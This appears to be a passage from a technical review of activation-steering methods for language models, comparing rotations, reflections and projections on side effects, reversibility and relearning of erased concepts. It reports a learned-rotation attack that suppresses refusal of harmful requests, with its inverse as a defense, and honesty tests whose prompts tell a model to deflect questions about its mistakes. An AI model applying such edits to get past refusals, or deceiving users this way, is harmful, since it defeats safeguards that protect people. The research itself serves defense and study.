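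Bunin and colleagues varied n, the number of dimensions in the rotated subspace, while rotating activations at every layer of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. At n = 2, a safety classifier's average rating of the model's answers barely changed. The effect grew quickly as n increased, then leveled off at 20 to 35 dimensions, less than 1% of the space, with no further gain up to n = 300. With n = 35, rotating at two of the 28 layers worked as well as rotating at all of them, and better than rotating at one.

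The learned plane may have failed because training didn't find a good one, rather than because two dimensions are too few. In the same model, Angular Steering's estimated plane did have a moderate effect. A rotation can move an activation by at most twice the length of the part inside the subspace. A random plane contains about 2.4% of a typical activation's length, and a random 35-dimensional subspace about 10%. So if B starts at random, a larger n lets the rotation move activations much further at the start of training.

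Bunin and colleagues also measured the side effects of each edit when they used it to reduce harmful answers. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and the percentage of 100 grade-school math problems that the model solved. "Cayley" and "Stiefel" are two versions of StiefelSteer that update Q differently during training.

| Edit | DeepSeek-R1 7B: perplexity / math | Falcon3-7B: perplexity / math |
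|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 / 60 | 6.1 / 60 |
| Angular Steering | 27.7 / 50 | 6.2 / 49 |
| Spherical Steering | 4,603 / 0 | 8.4 / 37 |
| Learned steering vector | 35.8 / 4 | 6.1 / 38 |
| StiefelSteer, Cayley | 24.5 / 58 | 6.4 / 56 |
| StiefelSteer, Stiefel | 26.1 / 65 | 6.1 / 55 |

Spherical Steering broke the DeepSeek model even though it preserved every norm. It turns the whole activation toward s, so a large turn removes most of the other content. StiefelSteer and Angular Steering can change only the part of the activation inside a small fixed subspace. StiefelSteer also had an advantage unrelated to geometry, because its training penalized side effects and the other two rotations involve no such training. Training a non-rotational edit with the same penalty would show how much the rotation contributes.

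The two versions of StiefelSteer moved activations to different places, so the learned rotation is not unique. Both ended up far from the estimated refusal direction. Bunin and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because two unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

### How rotations and reflections are related

Reflecting an activation along one unit vector and then along another rotates it in the plane of the two vectors, by twice the angle between them. For example, reflecting (3, 4) along (1, 0) gives (−3, 4), and reflecting that along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), gives (−4, 3). The two unit vectors are 45° apart, so the result is the 90° rotation from the first worked example.

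StiefelSteer can't produce a single reflection, because it starts at the identity and remains a rotation throughout training. A matrix's determinant measures how it scales volume and is negative if the matrix turns shapes into their mirror images. It is 1 for every rotation and −1 for a reflection. If a matrix changes gradually while always preserving length, its determinant can't jump from 1 to −1.

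The β edit can move continuously from the identity to a reflection because it doesn't preserve length in between. Its determinant, 1 − β, passes through 0 at projection (β = 1), where the edit removes the component along s.

Reversing an even number of components at once is a rotation. Setting Q = −I gives I − 2BBᵀ, which reverses all n components in the subspace and has determinant (−1)ⁿ. A pure reflection along eight directions, one of the settings Hao and Linzen tried on BERT, is therefore a rotation. With n = 35, StiefelSteer can reverse at most 34 components, because reversing all 35 would not be a rotation.

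This limit matters little for steering. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there is usually an axis along which the activations have almost no component. Rotating by 180° in the plane of that axis and the concept direction s reverses the component along s and changes almost nothing else. For example, a 180° rotation in the plane of the first and third axes sends (3, 4, 0) to (−3, 4, 0), the same result as reflecting it along the first axis.

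## Measuring damage to unrelated abilities

Editing an activation along a concept direction also changes how strongly the activation expresses any other feature whose direction overlaps with the concept's. The size of this side effect depends on the operation and is easy to calculate for each one.

### Side effects of an edit along s

Let f be a unit vector for an unrelated feature, such as politeness when steering a model toward honesty, and let ρ = f·s be its cosine with the steering direction s. A probe for the feature measures f·h. Addition changes h by αs, so the measurement changes by αρ. The β edit changes h by −β(h·s)s, so the measurement changes by −βρ(h·s), which is −ρ(h·s) for projection (β = 1) and −2ρ(h·s) for reflection (β = 2).

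Suppose ρ is 0.2 and activations have a norm of 100. A typical activation has a cosine of 0.05 with s, so its component along s is 5. An extreme one has a cosine of 0.6, so its component is 60.

| Edit | Change in the reading | Typical activation | Extreme activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add −20s | αρ | −4 | −4 |
| Projection | −ρ(h·s) | −1 | −12 |
| Reflection | −2ρ(h·s) | −2 | −24 |

Addition makes the same change to every activation, including those from text unrelated to honesty. Projection and reflection barely change the typical activation, but projection changes the extreme one three times as much as addition does, and reflection changes it six times as much.

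Suppose the component along s has mean m and standard deviation σ over a body of ordinary text. The average squared side effect is then α²ρ² for addition and β²ρ²(m² + σ²) for the β edit. If α = −20, m = 0 and σ = 5, this is 400ρ² for addition, 25ρ² for projection and 100ρ² for reflection. If m is 50 instead, the value for projection rises to 2,525ρ². Gemma-2-9B is a real example of a model with a large m, and plain projection at its last layer made half of the outputs collapse into repetition. Moving the zero point to m removes the m² term but leaves σ², so an offset helps less when activations vary widely along s.

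If an activation h starts perpendicular to s, rotating it toward s in the plane of the two vectors also shrinks its unrelated content, as the previous section showed. When the cosine between the activation and s reaches 0.7, the reading of even a feature with ρ = 0 has fallen by 29%. Addition leaves the unrelated content at full length in the residual stream, but RMSNorm shrinks it by the same proportion before it reaches the next sublayer.

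These formulas give the edited activation exactly, but they predict the model's output poorly. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, added steering vectors for about 50 behaviors to each of three models and had another model score the output from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant change was 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, and the best of several related measures explained 23%.

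Part of the trouble is that a cosine is the same whichever of two behaviors the user steers. Yet among pairs where steering each behavior significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Later layers transform the edit before it reaches the output, and a cosine similarity computed at the edited layer doesn't account for this. Ong and colleagues therefore used unedited text to fit a linear map from the edited layer to one four or five layers later, where they applied a probe for each behavior. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. This is accurate enough to choose which behaviors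 to test, but the tests are still necessary.

### A fair comparison between edits

Comparing two edits at the same coefficient is meaningless, since α = 2 and β = 2 measure different things. A fair test would go roughly as follows:

1. Estimate one direction and use it for every edit, at the same layers and token positions.
2. Match the edits on what they achieve. Pick a result, such as 20 percentage points more honest answers on validation prompts, and find the strength at which each edit reaches it. Plain projection has no adjustable strength, so in a comparison that includes it, the other edits have to match its effect.
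3. Fix all the settings, then measure both the effect and the damage on new data.
4. Repeat the test with a random direction, scaled so that it moves activations as far as the real edit does.
5. Measure perplexity on ordinary text, accuracy on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and the quality of open-ended writing.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows why the last three steps matter. The study applied contrastive activation addition to four models and seven behaviors. Raj chose each layer by its effect on the behavior, then chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The estimate was cautious because it used the lower end of a confidence interval. Raj then kept all the settings fixed.

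Steering shifted the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.125 on the validation data and 0.124 on the test data, so its effect on behavior carried over to new questions almost exactly. The limits on damage were met less reliably. On new data, only 9 of 24 steering settings passed both the behavior and capability tests under the 1-point limit, and 40 of 55 passed under the 3-point limit. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures under the 1-point limit may be sampling noise.

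The study used three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the concept vector did. All three had average effects near zero. The last control is the most useful here because it tests whether the concept vector steers the model more than a random vector that does equal damage by this one measure.

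Settings that met the 3-point limit on multiple choice still did harm that the three original benchmarks didn't show. On average, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell by 10 points. The average drop on GSM8K is more trustworthy than any single result, because each test had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear drop.

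Open-ended writing exposed other failures. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the same settings had worked on multiple choice. In Llama 3.1, some steered responses never ended. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting the model for the same traits, a baseline worth adding to any such test. Steered answers scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored about 79–82 and 88.

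Perplexity on fixed text, such as Wikipedia articles, measures how much an edit disturbs material it wasn't meant to change, while perplexity on generated text measures fluency. Householder pseudo-rotation left perplexity nearly unchanged on fixed text, which doesn't show that the steered answers were fluent. An edit aimed at a narrow concept also needs a test on neighboring concepts, like the one that used cow images to check MidSteer.

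### Does keeping the norm prevent damage?

Aparin and Gaintseva come closest to a matched comparison of the geometry itself. They tested six edits, all with the same difference-in-means direction:

| Edit | Keeps the norm | Same final cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed αs | No | No |
| Add a fixed αs, then restore the norm | Yes | No |
| Add αs with a separate α for each token | No | Yes |
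| Rotate to a target cosine | Yes | Yes |
| Rotate by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Rotate to a target cosine, then rescale the norm | No | Yes |

They used the same seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same four datasets as in their probe experiments. For edits with a target, they set the final cosine with s to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. For the others, they searched for the strength that gave the same cosine on average. They then measured the intended effect, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions. Edits with the same average cosine are matched on geometry but can still differ in how much they change behavior, so the comparison only partly meets the second condition above.

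They had earlier found that probes can read a concept from an activation's direction but not from its norm, which favors rotation because it changes only the direction. The norm was uninformative even in Gemma-2-9B, where norms varied far more than in the other models (a standard deviation of about 53% of the mean, compared with 6–9%).

In the steering experiments, rotation raised perplexity much more at high target cosines than addition with a separate α for each token, and it usually lowered MMLU accuracy more too. The two edits give each activation the same direction and differ only in its norm. To test the effect of the norm, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to each target and then multiplied their norms by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table shows perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's, and the change in the intended behavior in percentage points.

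| Target cosine | Perplexity, norm kept | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Effect, norm kept | Effect, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, making activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8. That norm gave the lowest perplexity of the four tested in every run. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the perplexity multiple fell from 453 to 282.

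This is solid evidence that the norm matters, but it matters most where the edit is already useless. A perplexity 84 times the normal level is better than one 152 times the normal level, but the model is still badly broken. At a target of 0.3, rotation had already achieved most of the available effect, and the larger norm made almost no difference to perplexity. In practice, turning activations less is more important than adjusting the norm.

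Addition did better at high targets, and the sweep suggests that this is because it also lengthens the activation. Addition leaves the part of h perpendicular to s unchanged, so if an activation starts at 90° to s and reaches a cosine of γ, its length is multiplied by 1/√(1 − γ²). That factor is 1.05 at a cosine of 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. Addition with a separate α for each token is therefore a rotation plus a stretch that grows with the angle of rotation.

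### How length can matter after RMSNorm

The same update turns a short activation further than a long one. For example, an update of norm 30 perpendicular to the activation turns an activation of norm 100 by 16.7° and one of norm 120 by 14.0°. Each later update in the network therefore has slightly less effect on the longer activation, which keeps a larger share of what it held just after the edit.

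A longer activation makes later layers' updates relatively smaller, which could protect fluency if strong steering gives those layers such unusual inputs that their updates do more harm than good. Aparin and Gaintseva instead hypothesize that a longer activation has more capacity to carry the concept and the context together. But RMSNorm makes the next sublayer's input identical at either length, so that sublayer can't use any extra capacity. Any benefit has to come from the size of the existing stream relative to later updates.

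Changes in length can't fully explain the damage, because restoring the norm after adding a fixed αs made little difference, even at high strengths. Some of the damage may come from editing the prompt's first token. In Llama and Qwen, this token's activation has a far larger norm than the others, so adding a fixed αs barely changes its direction, while rotation turns it as far as any other token's. Many attention heads attend to this token by default. Rotation by a fixed angle, which turns the first token too, also raised perplexity much more than adding a fixed αs and restoring the norm. Repeating the experiment with the first token left unedited would show how much of the damage comes from editing it.

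The study edited only one layer per model and did not test projection or reflection, though both are similar to edits it did test. Addition with α set separately for each activation to reach a target cosine of 0 is projection, with α = −(h·s). Reflection is a rotation that changes the cosine from c to −c. The mildest target cosine tested, 0.1, raised perplexity by about 10%, but this doesn't measure the effect of projection, which would barely move many activations from ordinary text.

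### COAST: moving along the cheapest path

The cosine calculation considers one unrelated feature at a time. COAST, the method by Nguyen and colleagues from the earlier section on least-change edits, averages over all of them. If an edit moves h to x, the reading of a feature f changes by f·(x − h). The expected squared change over features is

E[(f·(x − h))²] = (x − h)ᵀ E[ffᵀ] (x − h)

Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so COAST replaces E[ffᵀ] with the matrix M defined in that section, which Nguyen and colleagues estimate from 100,000 tokens of web text. M gives more weight to features that are common and strong in that text. A rare ability, such as reading a little-used programming language, would contribute almost nothing to M, so COAST would do little to protect it unless the user picks text that includes it.

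The search starts from the ordinary rotation toward s, then moves in whichever permitted direction lowers the expected damage fastest. Nguyen and colleagues prove that following this path continuously leads to the best possible vector. In their experiments, they took only a single step to save time, so the edit they tested improves on the rotation but is not the proven optimum.

One study compared COAST with plain rotation in four models, averaging over strengths from 0° to 180°. Accuracy is the mean over six benchmarks of 100 questions each.

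| Model | Accuracy: rotation / COAST | Perplexity: rotation / COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.95 / 65.70 | 6.60 / 6.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.10 / 60.43 | 5.67 / 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.41 / 71.39 | 2.81 / 2.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.88 / 72.17 | 2.15 / 2.15 |

COAST did better on math in all four models, but only by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and its effect on the target behavior was slightly stronger in three of them. It ran 0.9–4.0% slower than the unedited model and less than 1.5% slower than plain rotation.

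An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva may explain why there was so little to gain. They moved rotated activations off the plane of h and s while keeping the norm and the cosine fixed. A deviation of 0.2 radians (about 11°) raised perplexity by 22–23% on average, and by 32–43% along the directions in which activations vary most. So moving along high-variance directions does more damage, as COAST assumes, but plain rotation is already near the point of least damage in the directions they tried.

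Both COAST and plain rotation preserved accuracy much better than addition, which could lower it by up to 20% at the same steering effect. Most of the difference probably comes from the rule that sets the target. At a strength of θ, both methods give an activation with cosine c a new cosine of |c| cos θ, so an activation that barely expresses the concept moves very little, whereas addition moved every activation by the same amount.

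Under this rule, the experiment also covers projection and reflection. At 90° the target is 0, and plain rotation becomes projection followed by rescaling to the original norm. At 180° the target is −|c|, so the edit exactly reflects activations with a positive component and leaves the rest unchanged. The published averages combine all the angles, but they suggest that such edits do modest damage when their size is proportional to the concept's strength in the activation.

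### SKOP: keeping attention on the right tokens

COAST treats damage to unrelated abilities as a matter of distance, while *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) traces it to a mechanism. The paper's method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), applies to query steering, which adds a vector inside attention heads instead of to the residual stream.

A head compares a query q, computed from the current token, with a key k from each token it can attend to. The score for token j is q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the query vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. Adding λr to the query adds λ(r·kⱼ)/√d to each score. A softmax ignores any amount that is the same for every token, so only differences matter:

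change in the gap between tokens a and b = λ r·(kₐ − k_b)/√d

Suppose one important token has an attention score of 4 and 20 others have a score of 0. The important token gets 73% of the attention. If steering narrows the gap from 4 to 3, the token's share drops to 50%, although it still has by far the highest score.

Luo and colleagues found that in a context of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens. Steering often moved attention from them to the other tokens, and more so at higher strengths. Query steering works only by changing attention, so preventing every change would also prevent the steering. Removing the directions that account for just 20% of the variation in keys eliminated most of the steering effect.

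SKOP removes only the part of r that shifts attention between the focus tokens and the tail:

1. Run the unedited model on up to 4,000 ordinary examples and find each head's focus tokens.
2. Compute the differences between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens, and find the few directions that account for 90% of their total squared length.
3. Rank the heads by how strongly r would change the gap between focus and tail, per unit of its length.
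4. In the top 20% of heads, project those directions out of r. Use the original r in the others.

The projection acts on the steering vector before the model runs. Attention can still move among the focus tokens, and Luo and colleagues think this is how the edit keeps its effect.

The table shows their results in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first column averages scores from 1 to 4 for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility, which the edits were meant to increase. The last column averages accuracy on four tests of instruction following, science, common sense and math.

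| Edit | Target behaviors | TruthfulQA | Unrelated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Angular Steering | 2.12 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

The last two rows come closest to a matched comparison, because SKOP and plain query steering had almost the same effect on behavior. SKOP lowered scores on unrelated abilities by 4 points, while query steering lowered them by 33. In Gemma-9B, the losses were 7 and 32 points, respectively.

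The other rows are harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues ran each method at the strength that maximized its steering score and added the contrastive vectors at every layer. Panickssery and colleagues, who added one vector at one layer and avoided large multipliers, saw little change on MMLU. The 20.3 therefore reflects an aggressive setting, not addition in general. Angular Steering did less damage than most methods, but it also had the weakest effect on the target behaviors.

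A weaker vector would also do less damage, so Luo and colleagues ran a control that shrank the original vectors in the selected heads to the length they have after SKOP's projection. The control scored almost the same as SKOP on TruthfulQA (64.5 against 64.1), but its accuracy on common sense and math was 36.4%, against 62.6% for SKOP. Switching off steering in those heads gave 58.2 on TruthfulQA and 56.6% on common sense and math, both worse than SKOP. The improvement therefore comes from which part of the vector SKOP removes.

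Steering only the selected heads with the part of the vector that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain on TruthfulQA and 21% of its loss on unrelated abilities. Steering the same heads with the part SKOP removes produced 20% of the gain and 63% of the loss.

With plain query steering toward power-seeking, the lost attention sometimes made the model say that a math problem lacked a number it actually included, such as the price of a pizza. This happened in 11 of 100 problems, compared with 1 of 100 under SKOP. Overall accuracy was 53% with plain query steering and 70% with SKOP.

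A model is more likely to miss important tokens in long inputs. In another test, the model had to find a fact hidden in up to 16,000 tokens of text while steering pushed it to put its answer in quotation marks. At the full length, the model found the fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 72.6% with query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. It also followed the formatting instruction more often with SKOP than with query steering (71.6% of answers against 36.4%), although slightly less often at 1,000 tokens.

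The calibration examples included math problems from GSM8K, which was also one of the ability tests. Calibrating on instruction-following examples alone still gave an average of 52.4% on the four ability tests, and calibrating only on reading comprehension gave 42.7%. Both are well above the 26.6% for plain query steering, so the overlap doesn't account for the result.

SKOP does not yet apply to edits of the residual stream, which change keys, values and MLP inputs as well as queries. Cheng and colleagues found that attention scores contribute little to the effect of these edits on refusal. If changes in the scores still cause much of the damage to other abilities, freezing the scores could protect those abilities with little loss of control. They measured only the effect on refusal, so it is unknown whether other abilities would recover.

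## Whether an edit can be undone

The damage from an edit matters less if the user can undo the edit. Undoing it could mean switching it off, recovering the original activation from the edited one, or restoring weights that the edit changed. A user may be able to undo an edit in one of these ways but not another. For example, they can easily switch off a hook that projects out a concept, but they can't recover the removed component from the projected activation alone.

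### Switching an edit off

Any edit made through a hook leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it stops when the user removes the hook. A new conversation then runs as it would have without the edit.

An edit still affects a conversation after the hook is removed partway through. The text that the model wrote under the edit stays in the context, and so does the attention cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to save recomputing them. In layers after the edit, those keys and values were computed from edited activations, and the model continues to use them when it processes later tokens.

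An edit's effect through the cache can be tiny. *VERS* (2026), a study of steering in reasoning models, used a hook to add a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, then ran the same tokens through the model with and without the hook. The hook changed the probabilities of tokens right after a steered break, about 1% of all tokens, by a median factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities barely changed.

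A cached edit can also steer the model by itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and relies on later tokens attending to them. To remove an edit's effect completely, a user therefore needs to clear the cache and recompute it without the hook.

### Recovering the original activation

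Someone who knows an edit's formula can recover the original activation only if the edit never turns two different activations into the same one. The table lists what they would need to know besides the formula and its settings.

| Edit | How to recover h | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Add αs | Subtract αs | None |
| Reflection | Reflect again | None |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Multiply by the transpose | None |
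| β edit, β ≠ 1 | β edit of strength β/(β − 1) | None |
| Projection | Add (h·s)s | The original h·s |
| Set the component to a target value | Put h·s back | The original h·s |
| Rotation to a target angle | Rotate back | The original angle |
| Gated reflection | Reflect if the gate fired | Whether the gate fired |

A rotation can be undone by applying the transpose of its matrix, which rotates by the same angle in the opposite direction. In the first worked example, a 90° rotation sent (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Its transpose sends (x, y) to (y, −x), so it maps (−4, 3) back to (3, 4). Applying the LEACE-Switch edit of Gaintseva and colleagues twice restores the original activation, as with an ordinary reflection, even though the edit changes the norms of individual activations.

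Dividing the component along s by 1 − β undoes an edit of strength β. At β = 0.5, the edit halves the component, and a second edit of strength −1 doubles it back. At β = 1, the edit sets the component to zero, so its original value can't be recovered from the edited activation. At β = 0.99, recovery is possible, but it multiplies both the remaining component and any rounding error by 100.

Rounding affects the other inverses too. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. Adding 1,000 to a coordinate of 3 then gives 1,004, and subtracting 1,000 gives 4 instead of 3.

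An inverse also has to be applied before the next layer uses the activation. Subtracting a steering vector ten layers later removes the vector but not the changes it caused in the outputs of the layers in between.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, compare LEACE, which erases, with a filter that shrinks activations most along the directions in which they vary most, but never to zero. They show that a linear probe can compensate exactly for the filter by changing its weights and constant. Newly trained probes for seven traits, such as sycophancy and optimism, averaged 89.3% accuracy with or without the filter, compared with 66.3% after LEACE. The filter barely changed the activations in this test, so the algebra is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures that the filter can be undone.

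### Three edits that look reversible

Setting the component to a target value shifts different activations by different amounts. In the earlier zero-point example, 6 and 2 both became 2, so the affine edit of Marshall and colleagues loses as much information as plain projection.

An edit can preserve an activation's norm and still be irreversible. Rotation to a target angle preserves the norm, but in the earlier example it made three different activations identical, so the originals can't be recovered from the result.

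Gated reflection sends a component of −2 to 2 and leaves a component of 2 alone, so a 2 in the edited activation could have come from either. The missing information is only one bit per activation, and the rest of the activation may reveal it, since honest and dishonest text probably differ in more than one direction. Spherical Steering has the same problem because of its gate. Turning every activation by the same fraction of its angle to s would be reversible, as long as the fraction is less than 1. But with the gate settings described earlier and a maximum turn of 0.6, an activation at 93° from s ends up at about 49°, where an unedited activation may already lie.

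A user who expects to need the original activations can store the information that the edit removes. For projection, this is one number per token at each edited layer. With the autoencoder of Simai and colleagues, the user would under ideal conditions have to store only the concept's label. Sometimes the original stays in the model, as it does in the residual stream under Angular Steering.

Steered activations can also reveal the prompt to someone who doesn't reverse the edit. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) tested an algorithm that recovers a prompt from ordinary activations by trying tokens at each position until one matches. The steered activations matched no real prompt exactly, but choosing the nearest token at each position produced text close to the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

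### Restoring edited weights

Saving a projection into an output matrix W gives

W′ = (I − ssᵀ)W = W − sr, where r = sᵀW

The row r lists how strongly each input to the matrix wrote along s. Adding sr to W′ restores W, so the user needs to keep r to undo the edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rows for the token embedding and all 64 sublayer output matrices contain about 718,000 numbers in total, less than 0.01% of the model's weights.

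Without r, no one can recover the original matrix from the edited one, because sᵀW′ is zero whatever r was. Someone who inspects the model could probably find s, since none of the edited matrices write in that direction, but they would need a copy of the original weights to learn what the matrices used to write there.

A saved reflection needs no stored correction. Since sᵀs = 1,

(I − 2ssᵀ)(I − 2ssᵀ)W = (I − 4ssᵀ + 4ssᵀ)W = W

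Applying a reflection a second time restores the weights, apart from rounding each time the user saves them. Running the editing script twice by mistake therefore removes the edit without warning, whereas repeating a projection does no harm.

An added weight edit can sometimes be reversed without the original weights or a stored correction. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied edits that change a single fact by adding a rank-one matrix (a column times a row) to one MLP matrix. They split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces and deleted the largest few, assuming these contained the edit. They tested this on 310 edits. The table uses the best number of deleted pieces for each model.

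| Model | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT2-XL, the largest piece was almost parallel to the added matrix, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several pieces. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) uses a similar approach to reverse up to 50 chosen edits at once in a model with 100 edited facts.

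This approach works because the edit added something large to the matrix. A saved projection removes something instead, and deleting more of the matrix can't restore it.

### Does the inverse produce the opposite behavior?

Bunin and colleagues describe attack and defense with StiefelSteer as exact inverses. The attack applies a learned rotation M that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the defense applies its transpose Mᵀ, which should make refusal more likely. The algebra is correct. Because Mᵀ(Mh) = h, applying the transpose straight after the attack restores the original activation h.

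But a defender applies Mᵀ to activations that nobody has attacked. The later layers then receive Mᵀh, and the identity above does not predict how they will respond. Bunin and colleagues list this as a limitation and call the opposite effect an empirical observation.

A rotation and its inverse can fail to have opposite effects on refusal. Suppose refusal depends only on the first coordinate and an activation is (5, 0). Rotating it by 90° gives (0, 5), and applying the inverse rotation to the original activation gives (0, −5). Both edits set the first coordinate to zero, so they weaken refusal equally. A 180° rotation is its own inverse. The same is true in a larger subspace when StiefelSteer's Q is −I, and attack and defense would then be identical.

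The defensive edits reduced harmful answers in the two models where there was room for improvement, but it is less clear that inverting the attack was responsible. Bunin and colleagues write in one passage that the defense applies the inverse of the learned attack, and in another that defense requires training with refusals as the target, which would produce a different map. They also chose the number of edited layers separately for attack and defense. In the third model, the attack edited 20 layers and the defense edited one, so the two can't be inverses. A direct test would be to train only the attack, then apply its transpose at the same layers to unedited activations.

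The evidence is mixed on whether reversing the sign of a steering vector reverses its effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that negating vectors for several behaviors roughly reversed their side effects on safety. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) identifies 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction detected the concept well but adding it made the model express the concept less.

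### Recovering an erased concept

Even when projection permanently removes a component, the rest of the activation may still encode the concept. Linear erasure does not protect against nonlinear predictors. The nonlinear method in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) blocked one chosen type of nonlinear predictor, but other types still recovered the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that later nonlinear methods, including some that fine-tune the whole model, also left information about the concept behind.

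A projection can hide a concept from the nonlinear classifiers that researchers have tried if it removes enough dimensions. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) trained a projection to match the distributions of two classes, instead of only their means. On BERT vectors for biographies, it reduced a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% baseline. But it kept only 150 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. The autoencoder of Simai and colleagues kept profession accuracy at about 74%, with about the same gender accuracy.

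Fine-tuning can also bring a concept back after a user saves a projection into W′. If z is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, one training step with learning rate η changes the matrix by −ηgzᵀ. The change along s is −η(s·g)zᵀ, so the matrix starts writing along s again after one step unless s·g is zero. The matrices that read from the residual stream were never edited and can still respond to s, which may make relearning faster.

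A hook that stays in place during fine-tuning would keep removing the component. The model would then have to learn another way to represent the concept, and *LEACE* leaves open whether the model could learn a nonlinear one.

The closest evidence on relearning comes from other erasure methods. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six image generators from which different methods had erased Van Gogh's style. The researchers froze each erased model and trained small added weights for 100 steps, one image at a time. In one model, the share of images without the style fell from 99% to zero. In four others it ended between 1.5% and 18.5%, and in the sixth it ended at 72.5%. Protecting the erased weights from training would not have helped, because they were already frozen.

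Relearning also depends on which weights were edited. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) points out that most methods for erasing knowledge from language models edit the MLPs and overlook the token embeddings. After relearning, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 70–76% of questions about the erased concept when earlier methods had been used, but only 35% when the method had also edited the embeddings. A saved projection that skips the embedding matrix may have a similar weakness.

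Relearning also depends on the training data. In a small model built for *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), training on the erased concept alone restored it after every erasure method. Training on a mixture of all concepts restored it after two of the methods but did not easily restore it after a third, which used distillation (training on another model's outputs).

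These experiments assume that someone can train the model. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), relearning could restore knowledge erased from Yi-6B, but the knowledge did not return with rephrased questions, adversarial prompts, examples in the prompt or weights stored at lower precision.

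## How reliably each edit controls safety-relevant behavior

An edit meant to keep a model honest needs to work on prompts and situations that weren't used to choose it. Herbster and colleagues come closest to directly comparing how the operations affect honesty. They tested a fixed addition, a shift to a target component and a mirror reflection, all along the same direction s, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B.

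### Three edits for honesty

In each of 112 test scenarios, the system prompt (the operator's instructions) gave the model a role in which it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. An affected user then asked what had happened. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty, counting omissions as dishonest, and separately for coherence.

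A linear probe supplied the boundary m between honest and dishonest activations along s. With Δ as the distance between the two class means along s, the edits were:

- **Fixed addition:** h → h + αΔs, for every token
- **Shift to a target:** h → h + (t − h·s)s, only if h·s < m
- **Mirror:** h → h + 2α(m − h·s)s, only if h·s < m

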